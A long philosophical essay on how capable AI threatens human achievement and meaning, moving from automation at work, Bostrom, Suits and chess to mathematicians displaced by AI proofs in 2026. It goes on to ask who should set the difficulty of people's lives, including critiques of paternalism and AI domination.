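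An AI that can do a task does change how much a person's help is needed. Someone who carries a child out of a burning house is brave, and the child is alive because of her. If a robot was about to bring the child out anyway, she was just as brave but made much less difference. People who want to be useful therefore have more to lose from AI than people who want to test themselves, and many of them try to be useful through their jobs.

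### Achievement gaps at work

*Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) begins with Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion of the board game Go who lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired in 2019, telling reporters that even as the number one player he would not be at the top. Danaher and Nyholm think automation threatens ordinary workers with a similar loss, which they call an achievement gap.

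They start from the claim that achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful. To judge an achievement, they ask how valuable the output is, how far the person, rather than luck, produced it, what she sacrificed for it, and how voluntarily she did it. Effort is only one kind of sacrifice. A professional may find a marathon easier than an amateur, but she has given up years to train for it.

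Automation weakens three of these. It tends to move people to tasks with less valuable outputs. It lowers the cost of producing things, which is usually why employers want it. It also cuts the causal link between worker and product, as when a robot builds a car that workers used to build. It has less effect on how voluntary work is, though many people never had much choice about working. How much a worker loses depends on which tasks she still does.

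| Arrangement | Example | Effect on achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Total replacement | A machine does the whole job | None is left in that job |
| Maintenance | People repair the robots that build cars | They support the valuable work, like a musician's road crew |
| Following orders | A warehouse worker walks a route that an algorithm planned | She no longer plans or creates anything |
| Supervision | Engineers design a car and machines build it | Much survives, but AlphaGo's designers didn't find its winning moves |

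New hardships can replace the old ones. Uber drivers no longer have to look for passengers or plan routes, but they may work longer hours and worry about their ratings. Danaher and Nyholm reply that extra hardship doesn't make up for the loss if the task is less valuable.

They suggest four remedies and see problems with each. Employers could offer more autonomy and better company, but these may mean little if the job is stapling sheets of paper. A furniture factory could let workers carve each machine-made table as they like, provided customers want the carving. People could take pride in what their team produces, if their own part in it feels essential. Or they could look for achievement outside work, though automation may spread there too.

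Danaher and Nyholm modelled their term "achievement gap" on responsibility gaps, in which a machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame. The philosopher Daniel Tigard rejects the comparison. He argues that in a responsibility gap people want to hold somebody responsible but can't find a suitable person, whereas nobody looks for a worker to praise when a robot builds a car unaided. Tigard still accepts that workers may miss chances to achieve something, so his objection affects how we should classify the loss, not how bad it is.

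Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, questions the size of the loss, arguing that automation could remove some achievements without leaving fewer overall. Suppose an app diagnoses skin cancer better than most doctors can. Specialists lose an achievement, because their trained eye matters less, but a rural doctor can now save patients she would have lost. Scripter calls this achievement spread. He also describes achievement swaps, in which automating one task frees people for another. An economist told him that statistical software had taken over difficult, tedious calculations and left more time for modelling, which is also difficult but more enjoyable.

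Scripter considers an objection to the medical case. If a technology let anyone cure any illness by touch, healing would no longer be an achievement, however many people it saved. He answers that diagnosis is only one step and the rest of a doctor's work remains hard.

Scripter's argument therefore depends on what work machines leave for people. He borrows the medical example from a 2018 book by Kai-Fu Lee, who thought no machine could make patients feel cared for. As AI takes over more steps, people have fewer hard tasks to switch to, and the rural doctor's work becomes more like the healing touch. Scripter doesn't predict which effect will be stronger, and says philosophy can't settle the question.

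He is more convincing about the warehouse. Choosing a route between the shelves was never much of an achievement, so the worker's main complaint should be that she must follow an algorithm's instructions. Scripter calls this an autonomy gap, and giving her a harder job under the same algorithm wouldn't close it.

### Redundancy beyond work

People are redundant when a machine could do every useful task better than they can. In *Deep Utopia*, a review of Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy from deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do virtually all the paid work, but people can still run to get fit or study Italian to speak it. In deep redundancy, tiny robots could make people fit while they sleep, and an AI could edit their brains so that they know Italian.

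Bostrom thinks a better leisure culture would solve the shallow problem. Schools would prepare people for conversation, sport, art and the enjoyment of nature instead of for jobs. Hammerton finds this persuasive, partly because Bostrom gives historical examples of such cultures.

Bostrom's simplest remedy for the deep problem is to do things for their own sake. A cup of tea on someone's two-hundredth birthday may be as good as one she drank a century earlier, even if a machine could have drunk it more efficiently. People who want something more strenuous could take on tasks that an AI designs to stretch them, which he calls artificial purpose, or climb Everest unaided.

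Other people can supply purposes too. In one of Bostrom's schemes, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so the climber has somebody to save. Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review*, calls this kind of solution a little gimmicky and suggests a more natural version, playing in a match that one's community cares about. Another flaw is that the first person would be better off without the pledge, since it creates the sadness only to give the climber a purpose.

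A better example in the book is a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. A machine could tend her grave more reliably than her grandson, but it can't fulfill her wish because it isn't her descendant. Similarly, a girl who wants her father in the audience at the school play wouldn't be satisfied with a more attentive spectator. When people care who does something, a better performer can't replace the person they want. This remedy doesn't require inventing artificial challenges, but it offers little comfort to someone who hoped to cure a disease.

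Critics think Bostrom leaves much unsolved. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which nobody in deep utopia needs to do. Bostrom offers a theory on which loving and appreciating what is good can be enough for a meaningful life. Hammerton thinks this is plausible, but notes that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't say how much pleasure would make up for a lack of meaning.

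Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. If scientists could calculate from a person's genes and training exactly how much she will lift, a weightlifting contest would hold no surprises. People could refuse to look at the calculation, as they avoid hearing the score of a match they have recorded. But if everyone can also buy a stronger body, the contest needs rules about which bodies are allowed, and Alexander thinks much of the competition would then be over those rules.

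### The games nobody can describe

Suits reached a similar world by argument in the 1970s. In his utopia, mind-reading machines produce a house as soon as someone thinks of one. By his definition, anyone who still builds a house by hand is playing a game. Science becomes a game too. One of his characters wants to do research even though the computers already hold every answer, much as people solve crosswords without looking up the answers. Suits concludes that games are what people would do if there were nothing they had to do, and that playing them is therefore the ideal of existence.

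Suits goes too far in concluding that only games would remain in utopia, because watching a sunset or talking to a friend needs no obstacles. Even if he were right, games might just be the least bad option. But he identifies something people could still do when nobody needs the result. He urged people to start designing utopia's games immediately, so that its inhabitants wouldn't be bored.

The philosopher Christopher Yorke objects that we can't say what these games would be. Suits stipulates that nobody in utopia harms or wrongs anyone, which Yorke thinks excludes boxing and games that reward lying, such as *Diplomacy*. Utopians also mustn't be bored. That excludes noughts and crosses, which has a known best strategy, and snakes and ladders, which is pure chance. Yorke excludes chess too, because people with endless time could study it until they had nothing left to learn. The games that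 remain would be unlike any we know, so Suits is recommending a life he can't describe.

Yorke's standards are too strict. Good enough medicine could repair a boxer's injuries, and *Diplomacy* players have agreed to deceive one another. People could enjoy a game for ten years and take up another when it becomes boring.

He also argues that people with no needs at all would differ so much from us that we can't know what they would enjoy. Suits's utopians still have to eat and keep boredom away, so they haven't fully escaped need. But Suits can settle for a world in which machines meet people's material needs. People there would still want friends and admiration, and many would presumably compete for the admiration.

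### Chess after the machines

Yorke's worry about chess has partly come true, because computers are now far better at the game than people. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997, and a free phone app can now beat any grandmaster. But people still play. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in 2022.

Stronger machines haven't made a game between two people any easier. The winner still has to out-think her opponent, and a machine's knowledge doesn't help her unless she has learned it. Machines can also help people play better. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players. After superhuman programs appeared, the players made better decisions and tried more new moves.

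All this depends on keeping machines away from the board. Organisers of serious tournaments ban phones and search players for hidden devices. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, the international federation allows engines, so nearly every game at the top level is now a draw. Players still choose which lines to explore, but they contribute much less to the result.

Chess has survived better as a contest between unaided people than as a search for the best move. Someone who spent years studying an opening, hoping to discover the truth about it, can now watch an engine refute her analysis in seconds. Lee Sedol apparently wanted to be the strongest Go player, human or AI, and limiting competition to humans could not make him that.

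Chess is also an easy case because nobody outside the game needed its results. A machine that plays it well deprives players of a rank, but it doesn't replace anything they did for other people.

### Side characters

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels describe a rich, healthy society run by superintelligent machines called Minds. People there live about four hundred years and can have almost anything they ask for. Banks writes that the one desire the Culture can't satisfy from within is "the urge not to feel useless". It therefore sends some of its people to help less advanced civilisations.

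In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky doesn't think good works can give the Culture's people a purpose, because the Minds could do them better and faster. He compares the Culture to Narnia, where Aslan defeats the White Witch and the four children are "just along for the ride". He adds that a society needs a purpose beyond relieving suffering, or it would have none once nobody was left to rescue. He doesn't object to the existence of greater minds, and would like humans to grow into them gradually. In the meantime, he thinks designers should either keep superintelligences out of the pursuits people build their lives around, or create people who don't mind being overshadowed.

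A commenter recalls a scene from Banks in which a composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. The Mind says it could, but that this takes nothing away from his achievement, just as being able to fly to the top of a mountain takes nothing away from climbing it. Another commenter adds that there are still human chess players. Both are right about achievement, but the larger part of Yudkowsky's complaint is that people have no say in where the Culture goes, and a composer who writes every note himself can still have no say in that.

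Another reader doesn't mind, because he never expected to be the main character and only wants the story to continue. Most people already live this way. Few affect history, but their families and colleagues need them. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against handing over humanity's decisions than against any one person's life in the Culture.

A third reply is economic. A country can benefit from trade with another that is worse at making everything, so people might stay useful to the Minds. In one commenter's example, a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, while a person can make one widget or one gadget. Every widget costs the Mind two gadgets but costs the person only one, so the person should make the widget. But people also use resources. If the resources that support one person could run a second Mind, the comparison would be:

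- Two Minds: 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets.
- One Mind and one person: 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets.

Trade therefore guarantees people something useful to do only while building another Mind is impossible or too expensive. And someone who contributes one widget out of 501 may not feel very useful.

A more general criticism is that Yudkowsky only states his intuitions, which many people don't share. He answers that when the question is what someone values for its own sake, he can do little more than describe the alternatives and see which one people prefer. That is fair, but his essay can then persuade only readers who already dislike the future he describes, so a designer can't infer from it that everyone would feel overshadowed.

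### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Mathematicians already face being overshadowed by AI. Kevin Buzzard had been translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its models had completed a Lean proof of the theorem, by an older route than his. Buzzard congratulated the company in a post on his blog, Xena's *FLT* (2026).

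Four days later OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who didn't expect to prove another theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". He can still prove theorems, but redundancy has taken away the need for him to do so. The same week, Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, told students at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. The students were angry and interrupted him at every slide.

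According to anaguma (2024), in *anaguma's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already spent a year on the Navier–Stokes problem. They had worked with AI assistants themselves, but another AI still got there first.

On 6 October OpenAI released 719 more manuscripts. They covered sixteen problems that mattered to Hugo Duminil-Copin, who in 2022 won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) reports that he said, "They have annihilated my field of research." He cried that night and woke his daughter. Steven Strogatz of Cornell told Thompson that he was disoriented on some days and exhilarated on others, and that there was "enormous grief".

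Duminil-Copin has also described what he gained from a problem he never solved. As a young man he repeatedly tried to prove a conjecture in percolation theory, the study of how connections spread through a random network. According to 新智元's *菲尔兹奖得主深夜痛哭，吵醒女儿！数学家的体面，被AI一夜撕碎* (2026), a Chinese report on his reaction, he met one long-term collaborator while working on a simplified version of the problem and began working with another on a related problem. Ideas from his failed attempts later solved other problems. He compares open problems to lighthouses, because people who head for them learn to navigate and meet others on the way.

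His attempt was worthwhile even though it failed, but its benefits depended on the problem being open. A student can learn technique from a problem with a published answer, but such a problem is unlikely to bring researchers together for years.

In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Buzzard describes a doctoral student who was stuck on a step in a proof until ChatGPT solved it at the first attempt. The student then wondered what the point was. Buzzard himself wakes up every morning excited about the future of mathematics. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, has said he will not use AI at all. He belongs to the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members can commit to working without it.

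A commitment like this resembles the ban on engines in chess, but it protects less. When a chess player gives up engines, her opponent has to do the same, so the contest is intact. If Scholze works without AI, any proof he finds is still his own achievement, but he can't stop someone else from using a model to find and publish it first. An advisory group that includes three Fields medallists has asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that 25 medallists declared a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field.

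Suits would tell mathematicians to go on proving things as a game. Hampshire (2026), a beginner hoping for a career in mathematics, considers that advice in *The Dark Night of Mathematics* and finds it no comfort. Nobody will pay people to write proofs for fun, so mathematics would become a hobby for the evenings. Chess professionals can earn a living because spectators like to watch people play, but proofs have never drawn such crowds. Paying everyone an income could solve the financial part of this problem, but it wouldn't end the spiritual crisis Hampshire also describes.

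Others think mathematicians have mistaken their own purpose. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes William Thurston's remark that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. Bessis once announced a theorem on the last slide of a talk, hoping a younger mathematician would write it up properly. He now thinks that claiming the result destroyed anyone's incentive to do so. If credit goes only to whoever is first, a company that releases hundreds of results could have the same effect on whole fields.

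Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, makes the fullest case for optimism. He argues that the creative core of mathematics is finding concepts, and that proofs serve to check discoveries. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois later used the symmetries of the solutions to explain why. His ideas transformed algebra, while mathematicians largely forgot Abel's proof. Klainerman's own work on the stability of black holes runs to more than two thousand pages, and he can think of no goal more important than a shorter proof that shows what is really going on. He would welcome an AI that did the technical work, because he could then concentrate on the part he enjoys most.

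He is unhappy with how the results have arrived. He reports that Buckmaster felt pressured to release work before he and Alpöge could turn it into readable arguments, and he fears that doctoral students will get results from an AI without learning to think independently. But he denies that people will run out of reasons to strive, because solving a problem often raises questions nobody could have asked before.

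Klainerman hopes for an achievement swap, in which mathematicians give up proofs and keep concepts. This will work only if AI doesn't become better than people at concepts too. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would surpass people at conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible, partly because it demoralises the young, but it could still be true. In November, Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. A shorter proof isn't necessarily more illuminating, but AI can evidently do some of the tidying up as well.

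AI threatens understanding less than discovery, because nobody can understand something on another person's behalf. Scholze complains that two record-breaking elliptic curves found by AI came with equations but no explanation, so mathematicians learned nothing from them. An AI that explained its results better would resolve his complaint and might help him understand more than he could have alone, though he would not have made the discovery himself. That could be a good exchange for someone who went into mathematics to find out what is true, but Duminil-Copin would still have lost his lighthouses.

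## Who should set the difficulty

Duminil-Copin had no say in losing his open problems, because OpenAI decided to release the manuscripts. For now the woman with the novel is better off, since she can tell her assistant how much to do. But she might choose badly, and a more capable AI might be able to foresee it. There are four main answers to who should decide how hard things are for her:

- Free choice: she decides each time how much help to take.
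- Reflective endorsement: the AI gives her the help she would approve of if she knew the relevant facts and had thought it over.
- Game design: the AI predicts which level of difficulty will suit her and adjusts her circumstances to match.
- Stable rules: the AI improves the general conditions that everyone lives under and then leaves people alone.

### An easy way out that is always there

The case for free choice is that she knows things the assistant doesn't, such as whether she would rather finish the book or see more of her children this year. If she chooses wrong, she can usually change her mind tomorrow. One can also argue that extra options can't hurt her, because she can ignore any that are worse than what she is already doing.

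In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky accepts this argument for perfectly rational agents but not for people. He imagines a computer game in which every level has a side corridor that bypasses the enemies, leads straight to the goal, and supplies the items and experience the player would have earned by fighting. The corridor is always visible, and he suspects it would spoil the game even for someone who never used it. Readers of the essay gave real examples. One plays *Skyrim* on a hard setting and is tempted to lower it after every difficult battle. Another complains that players of *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* can get around almost every obstacle by crawling through vents.

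The most obvious danger is that the woman will use the corridor and regret it. Philosophers call it weakness of will when people do what they themselves think is worse, and a long project gives them many opportunities to do so. Suppose she has a 1 per cent chance each day of giving in and letting the AI finish her book. Over 300 days of writing, her chance of holding out is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent.

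Yudkowsky also thought that merely having the option does harm, because large menus make people less satisfied and resisting a cookie uses up mental energy. Later research gives little support to either claim. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues (2010) pooled 50 experiments on having too many options and found an average effect of almost zero. In 2016, 23 laboratories repeated an experiment on willpower and also found almost no effect. Temptation may still be unpleasant, but large menus and drained willpower are weak grounds for hiding options from people.

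An easy option can also change the value of doing something the hard way, even if it is never used. If the woman has a button marked "win", writing the novel herself may become a slightly greater achievement on Danaher and Nyholm's account, because it is more voluntary. But when the writing goes badly, she can no longer tell herself that the book won't exist unless she writes it. People who mostly want to write will therefore lose less from the button than people who need a reason to keep writing.

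People can keep their free choice and reduce the temptation by choosing in advance. In January, the woman could tell her assistant not to write any prose for her until she has a complete draft, and to wait a day before acting if she changes her mind. There is some evidence that such commitments help some people, though most won't make one. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account and told them they would lose the money in it if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 per cent signed up, but smokers who received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who didn't. Commitments can also bind someone who has since learned better, which is a good reason to have a delay instead of an outright ban.

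A delay is less reassuring when a single bad decision can do irreversible harm. In John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, adults can ask very intelligent machines to alter their minds. Nobody may stop them, even if the alteration destroys their judgement so that they can no longer ask for a reversal. Yudkowsky thinks it is not kind to offer people such powers before they could have acquired them by themselves. He would make people do more of the work when an act is more dangerous. For example, anyone who wanted to stimulate her own pleasure centres would first have to learn the neuroscience, and he hopes that by then she would be wise enough not to do it.

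Requiring people to learn the neuroscience first would at least slow them down. But a brilliant, reckless twenty-year-old would learn it long before a cautious person of average ability, and someone with severe depression might need the treatment without being able to study for it. The requirement tests whether people are clever and persistent, not whether they are choosing wisely. A waiting period and a second opinion would be fairer, though they would do less to keep the temptation out of sight.

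### The dignity of risk

Helpers have long tried to protect people with disabilities by removing difficulties from their lives. In 1972 Robert Perske, an American who worked with people with intellectual disabilities, published an article called *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, using the usual term of the time. He had visited Sweden and Denmark, where services let people travel around town, work in industry and have romantic relationships, and take the risks involved. American carers often protected the people they looked after from all of this. Perske thought such protection could smother people's hopes, and wrote that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety".

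His argument is partly about learning, since nobody learns to take the bus without sometimes getting on the wrong one, and partly about status. Other adults take ordinary risks without asking permission, so a carer who forbids such risks treats the person as less than an adult. English law now takes a similar view. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an unwise decision isn't enough to show that someone is unable to decide.

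An AI that made sure nobody's novel was ever rejected would put everyone in the position of Perske's overprotected patients. It wouldn't have to forbid anything, because it could secretly arrange for publishers to accept every novel. The woman could send her manuscript wherever she liked, but the AI would still be treating her as someone who can't cope with bad news.

Dignity of risk is a reason to let people take the risks they want to take, not to create new ones. A carer who hides the bus timetable to make a trip more challenging isn't respecting the person they care for. The argument is also weaker when failure is grave or irreversible. The woman can learn from a rejection and revise the book or write another, but she wouldn't survive to learn from taking two medicines that are fatal together. Dignity of risk also doesn't give her a right to endanger other people, for example by driving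 after a sleepless night of writing.

Whether a person understands a risk matters even when the risk is grave. Mountaineers know they could die, and most people think they should be free to climb anyway. Someone who mistakes one bottle of pills for another hasn't chosen to take a risk. An AI can respect people in both situations by making sure they know what they are doing, and by intervening without their agreement only when the harm is serious and they have misunderstood it or can't understand it.

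### What she would endorse on reflection

People sometimes ask for something that won't give them what they want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. A helper who knows this could tell him, let him look in both boxes, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond to box A, or let him make the mistake so that he is more careful with boxes in future. Telling Fred leaves the decision to him. Secretly moving the diamond makes his wrong choice succeed, which teaches him to trust a bad guess.

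If the woman asks the AI at midnight to write her last chapter and will regret it in the morning, her request is like Fred's request for box A. The best case for reflective endorsement is that it accounts for her reasons as well as her words. It can handle weakness of will, which free choice can't, and it doesn't have to assume that challenge is good for everyone. If she only wanted a birthday present for her sister and never cared about writing, she would presumably be just as happy with the AI's chapter after thinking it over.

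Yudkowsky describes three problems in working out what a person would want, which he calls spread, muddle and distance. Spread means the prediction branches, so that she might want either of two things depending on events nobody can foresee. Muddle means she contradicts herself, for example if she would resent the AI for writing the chapter and also for refusing. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to her as she is now. She would easily accept that she'll want to have written the ending herself, but she might need years of argument to accept that she should give up novels for poetry.

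Yudkowsky thinks human helpers should hold back a little, because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should let him decide. Yudkowsky makes an exception for something as powerful as a genie, since warning Fred about a fatal wish and then granting it would hardly help him. He would also demand more certainty before an AI steers people towards something than before it holds them back from something they will regret. By that standard, the assistant could readily warn the woman that she may regret handing over her ending, but it would need much better grounds to withhold help in order to turn her into a novelist.

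The main problem is that the AI's help changes what a person would endorse, which is also a problem when an AI alters people to make them content. If the AI coaches a writer for five years, she comes to care about sentences and is glad that it made her work. If it writes everything for her, she becomes a contented reader with free evenings and is glad about that too. An AI could therefore pick the future it already preferred and sincerely report that she would thank it.

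Yudkowsky's full proposal was that a superintelligence should combine what all of humanity would want and act only where people's wishes agree. That would stop one person's guess from deciding everything, but he didn't say how to calculate the combination. An ordinary assistant can do something much easier and ask her whether she wants to learn to write endings or just to have one. Her answer at midnight may be a bad one, but an answer she gave in January would be useful evidence.

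### The AI as game designer

Good game designers give players problems they can solve with an effort they will be glad to have made. A superintelligence could do the same for a person's whole life. It would predict what each person wants to achieve and how hard they would like it to be, then arrange the world so that about that much effort succeeds. This could suit people who don't know what they will enjoy, and the AI could adapt when someone is ill, grieving or tired, which no general rule could do as well. Flow theory also seems to support this, since tasks have to become harder as people improve.

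But a world that adjusts to the woman's ability may stop rewarding her for improving it. Chess offers a simple model. Under the standard Elo rating system, a player's expected score against an opponent rated *d* points below her, counting a draw as half a win, is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A designer who wants a player to have an expected score of 70 per cent has to match her with opponents rated about 147 points below her. When her rating is 1200 she plays people rated 1053, and when it reaches 1800 she plays people rated 1653. She has gained 600 points, but her results are no better, and if the designer hides the ratings she can't tell that she has improved.

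Chess websites avoid most of this problem by showing players their ratings. Players usually face opponents of about their own strength, so they win about half the time however good they get, but they can watch their rating rise. An AI tutor could similarly tell a student that this week's problems are harder than last month's. The designer's answer therefore works much better when people are told about the adjustment, and the experiments with adaptive games suggest that telling players needn't make the games less enjoyable.

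Telling people that the AI sets the difficulty doesn't give them back control over the result. If the AI makes publishing easier whenever the woman writes badly, she is in the same position as the man with the $250, and if she knows about it, she learns only that her effort made no difference. Game designers also have an easier task than a superintelligence because they can give each player a separate game. In a shared world, two applicants for the same job can't both get it after a satisfying struggle, so the AI must either let one of them fail or invent a job that nobody needs done.

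The designer's motives matter as well. A company that earns more when people play longer will be tempted to choose the difficulty that keeps them playing. Players who dislike the difficulty can stop playing, but nobody can switch off a superintelligence that arranges the job market.

### Better rules and no further help

Yudkowsky's own suggestion in *Free to Optimize* came from thinking about courts. He was puzzled that judges follow precedent even when they could now think of a better ruling, until he learned that people need to know what the law will be when they sign a contract or start a business. The law is meant to give people a predictable setting in which they can try to make their own lives turn out well, not to do that for them.

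He thinks a superintelligence could treat nature in the same way. People pray to gods because gods might make an exception for them, but nobody expects an exception from gravity, so people study it and build aeroplanes. The best help he could think of was a world with better rules. He wanted them to be stable, few, and simple enough for anyone to understand in a reasonable time and use. In the 2004 essay, he gives ageing as an example of a rule he would like to change.

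Under such rules, the woman might never get dementia or lose her home, but publishers could still reject her book. The AI wouldn't need to read her mind or decide how much failure was good for her. Writing better would improve her results, and she could plan ten years ahead without wondering how the AI would respond. Of the four answers, this one best preserves the counterfactual dependence that the $250 gift removes.

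The rules may be hard to keep simple. A commenter argued that people want rules about complicated things like harm and consent, which an AI could apply only with something like human judgement. Yudkowsky replied that people can predict a judge's complicated decisions because they think in similar ways, so a rule can be easy to follow even if it is hard to write down. That works for familiar cases, but he admitted that modern legal systems fail his test because nobody can know all the laws. His readers also disagreed about whether a sensible tax code would fit on a page.

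A more serious failure is that the same rules apply to people with different needs. If the rule is to leave people alone, the AI leaves alone both a woman struggling with a plot and a man drinking himself to death. Exceptions for emergencies would help him, but with enough exceptions the AI would again be managing individual lives. The choice of rules also sets a level of difficulty for everyone. Life is easier where food is free than where people must grow it, however little the AI interferes afterwards.

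Somebody has to choose the rules. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that sets up a better world, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it any more. But he says he would not program this in directly, because it is only his own idea of a good world. He would first have the AI work out what humanity would want on reflection. So in his view, humanity's considered wishes should decide whether people live under stable rules at all. This is fairer than imposing his taste, but it brings back the problem of finding out what people would endorse.

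### Dependence on a kind master

Even an AI that chose well for everyone might leave people less free. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow starts from a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that, if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Most researchers who worry about this try to make sure the AI would be a kind owner, but Sparrow thinks even a well-treated pet isn't free, because it can run about the house only as long as its owner allows it.

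He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. According to Pettit, one agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to take account of the other's interests as she sees them. It can dominate her without ever interfering, as a master dominates a slave even if he never gives an order. Laws can restrict citizens without dominating them, as long as the citizens can challenge the government and, in the end, remove it.

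Sparrow argues that even if designers could guarantee that an AI would never want to harm people, they would remain at its mercy, because it could still harm them if it did want to. He thinks people would be free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests. He doubts that designers could build such a limit into a superintelligence, and he points out that a fixed idea of human interests could turn out to be wrong. He concludes that the prospect of superintelligence is a strong reason to stop the research that might lead to it.

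The argument applies to all four answers if the AI has enough power. The woman can choose freely, and the rules can stay stable, only as long as the AI doesn't interfere. Yudkowsky's vanishing superintelligence would escape the objection if it really couldn't return, but then nobody could call it back to repair a bad rule. Whoever designs such a system has to weigh the danger of a permanent mistake against the freedom people lose by depending on something that could correct it.

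Sparrow explains why good results aren't a complete defence of an AI that decides how hard people's lives should be, but he doesn't show that domination outweighs everything else. A person might reasonably accept some domination in exchange for a cure for her child's cancer, just as people accept dependence on surgeons, though they can sue a surgeon. His point also applies, to a lesser degree, to present assistants. A company can change overnight how readily its assistant writes people's essays, and users who had organised their studies around the old behaviour can do little except go elsewhere. Advance notice, a choice of settings and a way to complain would give them more control.

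### Measuring how much a person controls

Some researchers want to avoid guessing people's goals altogether. They propose that an AI should maximise a person's empowerment, which is roughly how much her actions can affect what happens next. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined it with information theory. If *A* is the person's action and *S*′ is the later state of the world, her empowerment in her present state *s* is:

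*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*), where *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*) = *H*(*S*′ | *s*) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*, *s*)

*H* measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The formula takes the uncertainty about what will happen and subtracts the uncertainty that remains once we know what she does. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose among her actions, including at random.

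If a person has four buttons and each reliably produces a different outcome, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome before she acts and none afterwards, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If all four buttons produce the same win, the outcome was never uncertain, so her empowerment is 0. Empowerment therefore captures Yudkowsky's complaint about rigged results, because an AI that maximised it would have no reason to make her win whichever button she pressed.

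It might still remove all the difficulty. The table compares the two sets of buttons with two simplified versions of writing a novel, where the only outcomes are a published book or no book.

| Situation | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Four buttons with four different outcomes | 2 bits |
| Four buttons that all produce the same win | 0 bits |
| If she tries, she has a 50 per cent chance of publishing; if she doesn't, she has none | 0.32 bits |
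| If she tries, she always publishes; if she doesn't, she never does | 1 bit |

An AI can thus triple her empowerment by making sure that every attempt succeeds. Empowerment measures how many outcomes she can reliably bring about, so a real chance of failing lowers it. The formula doesn't include effort, so three years of work and pressing a button count the same. If she had four buttons that each produced a different finished novel, she would have more empowerment than in either earlier case.

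Researchers have nevertheless found empowerment useful for building assistants. *AvE* (2020) applied it to AI systems that help people, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposed that an assistant should maximise the number of futures a person's actions can bring about. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) used the idea to train language models that help people write code.

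Their method has the assistant supply the next few words of a program when they are obvious, since it hardly matters who types them, and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. A language model helps find that point by estimating how likely each successive word is. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, and the researchers set the limit at 0.5. The running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and then 0.31, which is below the limit, so the assistant learns to suggest the first three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

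Ellis and colleagues tested the assistant on 18 people, who each spent 15 minutes with it and 15 with an untrained version of the same model. Seventy-eight per cent said they would enjoy using the trained version more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained version, and people accepted 8.1 per cent of them, compared with 6.2 per cent. They also deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained version's suggestions were only about half as long, so people may have liked it partly because it interrupted them less.

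This is a sensible way to help an experienced programmer, but the text a language model predicts easily can be what a beginner needs to practise. The solution to a standard exercise is easy to predict because thousands of students have written it before. The study measured what people preferred and accepted, and whether simulated programmers solved their problems, but not whether anyone learned to program better.

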